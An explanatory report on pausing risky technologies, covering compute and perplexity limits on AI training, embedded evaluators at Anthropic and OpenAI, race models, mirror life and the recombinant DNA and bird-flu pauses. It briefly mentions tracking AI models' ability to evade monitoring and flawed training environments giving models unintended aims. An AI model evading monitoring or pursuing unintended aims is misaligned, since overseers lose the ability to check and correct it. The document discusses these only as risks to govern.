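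backslashN called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. That goes a little too far. One reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. The draft treaty's limit is also 100 times lower, so a model could take far less than 10^26 operations and still be forbidden. Scher and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. The disclosure does more damage to existing laws and to the assumption that a frontier model must come from an enormous site.

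According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers begin at a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, and McCandlish thought this might affect Anthropic more than most rivals because it trains models more efficiently. He also wanted regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is accelerating research. Both are better guides to danger than the number of operations, but satellites can't detect either.

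### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed a measure that does register better algorithms. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p_i is the probability it gave to the i-th token that actually appeared, its average loss over a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2. It would be as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Lower perplexity means better prediction, whether it comes from more chips or a cleverer method.

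*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's perplexity figures and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

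Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which. Models would have taken about 11 months to pass through that range at the earlier rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had met a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Such a pause would give outsiders a number to check.

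A model's average loss per token is difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,400. If one divides the passage into 2,000 tokens and the other into 2,500, their average losses are 0.70 and 0.56, and the second looks far more advanced. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this distortion. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily prepare a common test text.

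Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve, but he had three objections to using loss as a limit, the first being that loss ignores reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese account of his article, gives the scores he used, from a composite measure of capability.

| OpenAI model | Capability score | Loss after the first stage of training |
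|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | Almost the same as o1 |
| o1 | 142.5 | Almost the same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Lower than o3 |
| o3 | 149 | Higher than GPT-4.5 |

A limit on how low a model's loss could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity, which is calculated from loss. A company forbidden in 2023 to go below GPT-4's loss could still have made most of the progress of those years.

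Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its reported loss worse without weakening its model. His third is that a limit on the first stage would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater danger of models acquiring unintended aims. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a related worry that laboratories could use the period of the limit to find better ways to train.

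The first objection is the strongest because it rests on models that already exist. The second is serious but manageable if competent auditors can read the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues state that condition and note that Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance. They still favour the limit as a first step, because companies could add restrictions on later training once they had accepted the principle.

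Compute and perplexity each measure some of what the other misses. Compute, counted in operations, includes reinforcement learning but doesn't reflect better algorithms, while perplexity reflects better algorithms in the first stage of training but nothing after it. More efficient reinforcement learning would barely change either measure. Kaplan therefore wants to track three other things: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outsiders can learn these only from the company or from someone inside it.

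### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to place an outside team inside Anthropic, with continuing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared it to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

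The argument for placing evaluators inside companies is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before release, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model can reveal. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it stands to gain from embedding evaluators, but the same problem applies to a pause on training, because a breach would begin long before there was a product to test.

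Anthropic began the arrangement on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that METR, a non-profit, would publish the results of its assessments, and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic kept the right to remove some sensitive information from what they published.

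METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and to describe the important ones. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

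In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That finding was awkward for Anthropic, which suggests that the evaluators did not just repeat what the company told them.

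OpenAI's version is narrower. Altman had matched Amodei's promise in September, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms give them less access than an employee has. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

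Bank supervisors have a stronger position than AI evaluators, who work under a contract with the company and publish what the contract allows. At the largest American banks, government examiners work on site throughout the year and have a legal right to the bank's records, and the bank cannot edit what they tell their agency. Most of their findings are confidential, but they reach an authority that can act on them. Even this access doesn't guarantee that a bank will fix the problems they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors.

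An embedded team can confirm that a particular training run stopped, that a safety check took place, or that a monitoring system covers the models it is meant to. It is harder to show that no forbidden run is under way anywhere in the company. Anthropic made a claim of this harder kind in November, when it announced that it had delayed training its next model. Checking that claim fully would require accounting for everything the company's chips were doing.

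*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, recording the hours used, the type of chip, the model, the data and the purpose. Auditors would divide the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and the company would publish the totals. In the paper's example, an unconstrained company spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities research, and a company that has agreed to slow down spends 20 percent. Dean and Larsen don't think basic record-keeping would withstand a company determined to cheat, but they estimate that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

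Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a step toward making breaches detectable. It gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its AI agents. The company wants outside evaluators to monitor such figures, but until they do, the public has to trust the company's own reporting.

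A company most wants to hide its methods from its rivals, who also most need to know whether it is keeping a pause. Rivals need only a trustworthy yes or no, which eases this conflict, and METR could publish its main conclusions even with the evidence removed. The answer also has to arrive quickly. METR published its judgment on the models of 15 July 16 weeks later, on 5 November. At the rate OpenAI's loss was falling in 2026, its models would cross the window that Pachocki wants companies to approach with care in less than half that time.

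## How many actors have to hold back

When any one actor can break a pause, the actor with the most favourable view of the paused activity decides whether the pause holds. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. They imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen judge that the costs exceed the benefits, but one judges the opposite and releases the particles, and the temperature falls by almost a degree. The country that acts need not be selfish. In the paper's model, every actor wants what is best for everyone and chooses wrongly only because its estimates contain errors.

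### How honest mistakes add up

Suppose an act has a true value V for the world, which nobody knows. Each of N actors estimates V with an independent random error and proceeds if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one actor proceeds is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Let V be −1, so the act is harmful, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor then proceeds only after overestimating the value by more than 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. The table shows how quickly such mistakes accumulate, and how the results change if each actor expects a private gain of 0.5 from going ahead, such as fame or profit, or if the actors vote and obey the majority.

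| Actors | At least one proceeds | At least one proceeds, with a private gain | A majority votes to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 84% | 3% |
| 20 | 97% | over 99% | under 0.1% |

Real errors are rarely independent. Scientists who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, so 20 laboratories may hold only five or six separate opinions. That weakens the curse but also makes a vote less useful, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. Private gain, such as the fame and profit that He Jiankui sought, makes the curse worse.

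### What the optimist should do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should do so just rarely enough to remove the bias towards acting. The simplest way is to share data and reasoning before deciding, though people often still disagree afterwards.

An actor can also set a higher bar without talking to anyone. Experienced bidders at an auction bid below their own estimate, because the winner is usually the person who overestimated most. Similarly, an actor can ask what the act would be worth if everyone else able to do it had decided against it. In the paper's example, where true values also vary around zero, the best bar is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. If the true value is −1, a bar of 1 cuts the chance that any of four actors goes ahead from 50 percent to 9 percent. The weakness of this method is that the most confident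 actor has to discount their own judgment the most.

The remaining remedy is for an actor to defer to others in what it does, even if it still disagrees with them. It can defer to existing law, to a vote, or to a guess at how a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues give the recombinant DNA moratorium as an example. American microbiologists agreed to it in mid-1974, and it held until they settled the rules together at Asilomar the following February.

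Voting raises the question of who should vote. If only actors with the capability can vote, people who never acquired it because they thought the project was a bad idea are left out. In embryo editing, companies that raised money to do it would have a large say, while the people who would live with the results would have none.

The main objection is that deference would block good acts as well as bad ones. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it would be wrong to leak them, but Daniel Ellsberg did, revealing how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two more examples: Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that people already conform too much, and that anyone who wants caution should point to a specific harm. Bostrom and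 colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might not have done good overall. But they say that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that scientists now face less pressure to conform than they did before the Enlightenment.

The objection is persuasive for most of science, where other people can catch a mistake. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass the drug on, because later trials are designed to detect them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. Heritable editing, mirror life and advanced AI each fit at least one of these descriptions, and nobody can retrieve a self-replicating organism after its release.

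### Counting the capable actors

Whether a pause holds depends on how many actors could break it before it ends, which may be far more than have signed any agreement. That number rises as the work gets cheaper and easier, and a longer pause gives more newcomers time to acquire the means to do it. Nobody keeps a register of capable actors, so the figures below are rough estimates.

| Paused activity | Capable actors, roughly | What limits the number |
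|---|---|---|
| Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Dozens of teams now, hundreds within a few years | Editing skill, a cooperative clinic and willing parents |
| Releasing a few grams of particles | Many thousands | Almost nothing |
| Cooling the planet with particles | Dozens of states could pay, but few could persist against opposition | Special aircraft, money and years of flights |
| Training a frontier AI model | Three at the front, perhaps ten within a year | Chips, power and expert staff |

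The estimate for embryo editing starts with fertility clinics, about 450 of which report to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention alone. Their embryologists already know how to inject an egg. Far fewer people have edited human embryos, but a clinic could hire them. A small particle release needs only a balloon and a common industrial gas, as Make Sunsets showed. Weather services launch balloons from about 900 sites around the world every day, and hobbyists launch them too.

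Estimates of who could afford planetary cooling differ widely. Armstrong wrote that most cities should be able to. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost an average of about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years. That is too much for most cities, but Smith and Wagner thought dozens of countries could fund it. Other governments would also have years to stop the flights, and Armstrong considers it very unlikely that one city would go ahead over the rest of the world's objections.

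Far more organisations want to build advanced AI than have the means to do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few of those programmes could train a frontier model today.

### Mirror life, a pause that nobody is ready to break

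Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, as Cara (2026) explains in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Immune cells and many antibiotics recognise their targets by shape, so they might not work against it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not work either.

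In December 2024, 38 scientists (the count in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) published a warning about mirror organisms in *Science*. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the goal. According to Common Dreams, the scientists wrote that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and asked funders not to support such work. In a passage quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, they said the ability to create mirror organisms was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments.

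The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that a scientist named Perrin criticized the warning's account of the danger and wanted a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond and which drugs might work. Ruslan Medzhitov of Yale, a co-author of the warning, told the association that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed", because an accidental escape could be devastating.

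After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would pose no severe risks, according to Think Global Health. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports these steps and notes that the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed negotiating an international code of conduct, with voluntary commitments from scientists and funders.

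Most of the signatories have given up very little so far. Adamala gave up a real project, but writers in Think Global Health know of no scientist who now has the long-term goal of creating mirror life, and BBC Science Focus describes a mirror cell as impossible for now. No actor has been both willing and able to go ahead, so the pause has never been tested. The fact that nobody has broken it is therefore no evidence that a similar appeal would restrain an AI company partway through training a model.

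One advantage of pausing this early is that it can keep the number of capable actors at zero. Scientists could also agree to stop short of the hardest intermediate steps, such as building a mirror ribosome, the machinery a cell would need to make mirror proteins. The same approach could not have kept people from gaining the ability to edit embryos, because CRISPR was too useful for other things.

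Mirror chemistry has other uses, which will make limits on it hard to maintain. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so they could be used in long-lasting drugs. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board noted that laboratories had already built several basic mirror parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. It warned that further progress could make assembling an organism cheaper and widen the range of people who might try. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible way to detect mirror life, but detection would help only if it came before an organism spread.

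### How long the leading AI developers could wait

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made the strongest public models. If each decided alone whether a step was safe, with the same errors as in the table, at least one would take a step of value −1 about 40 percent of the time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

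The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at about seven months, based on a 2026 estimate. The strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are also Chinese, so they are at least about as far behind. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. That figure is older and hard to convert into time, because the last two points on a test can take months to gain.

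If the leaders slow to a fraction f of the followers' speed, a lead of L months lasts L ÷ (1 − f) months. The table applies this to a seven-month lead, assuming both sides currently advance at the same rate.

| What the American leaders do | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|
| Stop completely | 7 months |
| Continue at half speed | 14 months |
| Continue at three-quarters speed | 28 months |

These times may be too short. Followers may slow down as they catch up, as they do in Gan's model, and controls on chip exports may slow Chinese developers further. Leaders may also have stronger models that they have not released, in which case the public gap understates their lead. But a follower that gets more chips or finds a better training method could catch up sooner.

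American developers hold the seven-month lead as a group. A company that stopped alone would lose its place to an American rival long before a Chinese one caught up. To use the whole lead, the leading companies would have to agree among themselves, though there are only a few of them.

A longer pause has to cover more actors. Finke imagines a state outside an agreement that was far behind, but acquires enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, and developers have completed one frontier facility in about four. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists, among the questions that need research, how international a halt must be and on what time scale. China's present lag suggests that American companies could wait for several months without it. A halt of a year or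 two would also need Chinese developers, and a longer one would need every state that could obtain the chips.

Abiri draws a different lesson from the short lead, arguing that it makes little sense to give up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears in months. This is a good argument against racing for a permanent lead, but it is less convincing to someone who believes a few months could be decisive because AI may by then be speeding up its own development.

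### What adding teams does to safety

Rivals can also push one another to take greater risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

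Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By cutting safety slightly, a team raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ ÷ (e·n), up to a maximum of 1

Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. The next table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with e = 1. Cutting corners can make up for a large difference in skill when μ is 2, but skill matters much more when μ is 10.

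| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that can win safely.

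Knowing how far along each team is also makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, whereas a team without this knowledge sets its safety level for the average case. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do, so this result may not count against the monitoring that a pause needs.

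The result changes when firms can watch each other stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. Once the danger is high enough, a firm prefers to stop if its rival has stopped, so either firm can safely stop first if the other would see it immediately. The argument extends to any number of firms, because each one that stops knows that the rest will notice. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. But faster news is not always better, because when trust is moderate it can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

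Taken together, the two models favour having embedded evaluators tell rivals only whether a company is holding back, and not how capable it is.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, an economics paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about the number of actors. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects the result to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that staying out of the race would not protect a firm from the disaster, which is much the same reason Tan gives. The model also offers some hope when there are few firms, because one that credibly commits to slowing down gives its competitors a reason to slow down too.

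### Why a small field can still race

Reducing the number of actors leaves fewer who could make a mistake, but it can make each remaining rival more threatening. We can see this with the invented numbers from the earlier illustration, using two actors and a 50 percent chance of being caught. If the damage from losing to the rival is 10, each actor holds back as long as it thinks the other is less than 30 percent likely to proceed. If the loser forfeits everything and the damage rises to 30, that limit falls to 10 percent.

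How closely the rivals are matched can matter more than how many there are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team's capability is known, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. Two equal teams therefore take no precautions, while a team with a large lead can be careful even if it has 20 weak rivals. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a large enough subsidy to one developer lets it win and stay safe. That might work within one country, but it is unlikely to reassure a foreign government.

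Other work suggests that a close race is sometimes safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, compare competing states to runners near the finish. A runner far behind gives up, and one level with the leader can win without cheating, so the runner most tempted to cheat is a little way back. In their model, this happens when the states are bitter rivals and the laggard is fairly capable, and the shared danger then falls if the laggard catches up. When the rivalry is milder or the laggard is weak, catching up raises the danger. An experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), also links risk-taking to being behind. A Chinese developer seven months back could be in that position, which is a reason not to treat the American lead purely as spare time.

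Even two firms that would both profit from slowing down may fail to do it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms vary their speed while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leading model gets ahead of safety. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for the danger that racing brings:

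- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up, so it races. Two firms that were level, however, would both earn more by pacing together.

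Secrecy makes pacing even harder. If a company uses new models internally for months before releasing them, its rival won't see a breach until the release, and the company can build a larger lead in the meantime. In the middle range of danger, even two firms that would both prefer pacing can sustain it only if this delay is short enough.

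## How and when a pause ends

It is easier to give up an experiment for a few months than for good, so how a pause is due to end affects whether people keep it. A pause can end on a fixed date, at a scheduled meeting, or once a set condition is met, or it can have no stated end.

The earlier illustration with invented numbers shows why a pause is more likely to hold if it ends soon. Four actors with a 50% chance of being caught hold back while the gain from going ahead stays below about 4.4. Suppose that gain is a head start that grows by 0.4 a month until the pause ends and everyone else may start. Breaking the pause is then worthwhile only when more than 11 months remain. A six-month pause therefore holds throughout, while a two-year pause is at risk for its first 13 months. If a pause has no stated end, the head start has no limit and the pause is always at risk.

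The drawback of a fixed end date is that everyone can prepare for it. If a company spends a six-month pause buying equipment and planning later work, and so keeps up half its normal rate of progress, the pause delays the technology by only three months. Finke points out that opponents of renewal can also time their lobbying to a known date.

Scheduling a meeting to review the pause makes the wait look short but doesn't guarantee that the pause will end, so preparing to race ahead when it ends is riskier. Much then depends on who attends the meeting. Setting a condition for lifting the pause ties its end to the reason for having it, but nobody can say how long the condition will take to meet, and someone has to judge whether it has been met.

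| Pause | How it was meant to end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | After one year, with renewals | The American promise lapsed at the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | At an international meeting | The meeting ended it after seven months |
| Geoengineering, 2010 | When the science justifies it | Still in place |
| Bird flu transmission, 2012 | After 60 days, later replaced by a condition | The researchers ended it after a year |
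| Heritable editing, 2015 | When it is safe and society broadly agrees | He Jiankui broke it within three years |
| Mirror life, 2024 | If compelling evidence shows it is safe | Untested |

Fixed end dates are also common in proposals that nobody adopted, such as the calls for five-year and ten-year halts to heritable genome editing and the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause on training larger AI models.

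### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg and his group at Stanford University planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the group, described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Robert Pollack, who worked at the laboratory, then telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the viral genes could end up in bacteria that live in the human gut.

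By 1973 joining DNA had become much easier. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had put new combinations of genes into the gut bacterium *E. coli* and, with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had made it copy frog DNA. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974.

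Their letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1 would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where such bacteria did not already have it. It also covered new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics.
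- Type 2 would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings called plasmids that bacteria carry.

The 11 signatories were less strict about joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They asked scientists to weigh such experiments carefully and not undertake them "lightly". They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they wanted an international meeting early the next year.

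The 1974 letter calling for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments described the end of the pause in two ways. It first asked scientists to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. At the end, it asked them to wait only until "attempts" had been made to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution" of the open questions, a condition almost any serious effort would meet. In practice, the Asilomar meeting decided when the pause ended, and scientists knew in advance roughly when that meeting would take place.

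About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with lawyers, officials and reporters. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, four lawyers lectured the scientists on their legal responsibilities if an accident occurred. On 27 February, seven months after the letter, the scientists agreed to resume the work under strict precautions. They had little data on the risks, and some prominent participants opposed the restrictions.

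The conference's recommendations served as interim rules until NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and required two kinds of containment for others. Physical containment included sealed cabinets and filtered air, while biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The riskier an experiment seemed, the stricter the precautions. NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that most such experiments had become unregulated and that good high schools taught some of them.

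### Did anyone break it?

Berg and Maxine Singer write that the pause was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same words. No breach has come to light, but nobody inspected laboratories, and both Berg and Singer helped organise the Asilomar conference. A scientist who secretly made a type 1 plasmid in autumn 1974 would have left no public trace unless they published the result.

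Scientists were tempted to break the pause, however. The letter reported that several groups were planning to combine DNA from new sources. Many scientists protested against the request to wait. The techniques existed, and the results would have made careers. The pause therefore probably held under temptation, and no one can say the same of the pause on mirror life. It helped that the wait was short, that the field was small enough for its leaders to know one another, and that NIH paid for much of the work on both sides of the Atlantic.

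Critics call the pause narrow because it dealt with accidental infection and left out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people. Berg and Singer confirm that the organisers deliberately left ethics and law off the agenda, partly for lack of time and partly because they considered such alterations too speculative. Critics also call the pause self-serving because, on their reading, scientists accepted a few months of restraint to avoid years of legal restrictions. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

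In November 1974, four months into the pause, Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Both had signed Berg's letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces how the early cloning experiments raised both fear and commercial excitement. The patent filing did not breach the pause, but it shows that people can use a pause to prepare for what comes after it.

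Self-interest doesn't make the pause a failure. A scientist who expects legal intervention after an accident has a good reason to be careful. The halt worked partly because it was narrow enough that most molecular biologists could continue most of their experiments. The drawback of the narrow agenda was that the public had its say only after the scientists had settled the rules. Fredrickson describes five years of angry hearings, town meetings, draft laws and lawsuits. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

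The original fears turned out to be exaggerated. Berg and Singer counted millions of experiments over 20 years and found no documented harm to public health. The pause was still a reasonable precaution, since nobody could have known this in 1974 and the delay was only seven months.

### The bird flu pause

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2012 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Late in 2011 two teams showed that altered viruses could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. An American advisory board at first wanted the journals to leave out key details because it feared someone would use them to make a weapon.

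On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause. They stopped experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, as well as work with H5N1 viruses that already did, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments review its safety.

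The 60-day pause was due to end on 20 March, but in February participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended continuing it until the relevant authorities had fully clarified the safety and security conditions for the work. The researchers agreed, so the pause no longer had a fixed end date, and ending it depended on the authorities.

By autumn, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable for everyone to wait until the last country had decided on its rules. They accepted that scientists should not restart in countries that had yet to decide. But they argued that the virus was still evolving in nature and that further experiments would help health authorities recognise dangerous mutations. Fouchier later objected more bluntly to an open-ended pause, telling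 Greenfieldboyce in *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research* that the American review might take another one, two or three years and asking, "So, how long do you want us to wait?"

Forty researchers declared the pause over on 23 January 2013, 369 days after it began. They wrote in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) that the pause had met its aims in some countries and nearly met them in others. Work could resume country by country. According to *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (CIDRAP News, 2013), the Netherlands and China were ready, and other European Union countries were ready in principle. Canada required its highest level of containment, one step above the enhanced level that the researchers considered sufficient. Japan was still reviewing its policy. Researchers in the United States, and those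 elsewhere with American funding, were not to restart until the American government had finished its rules.

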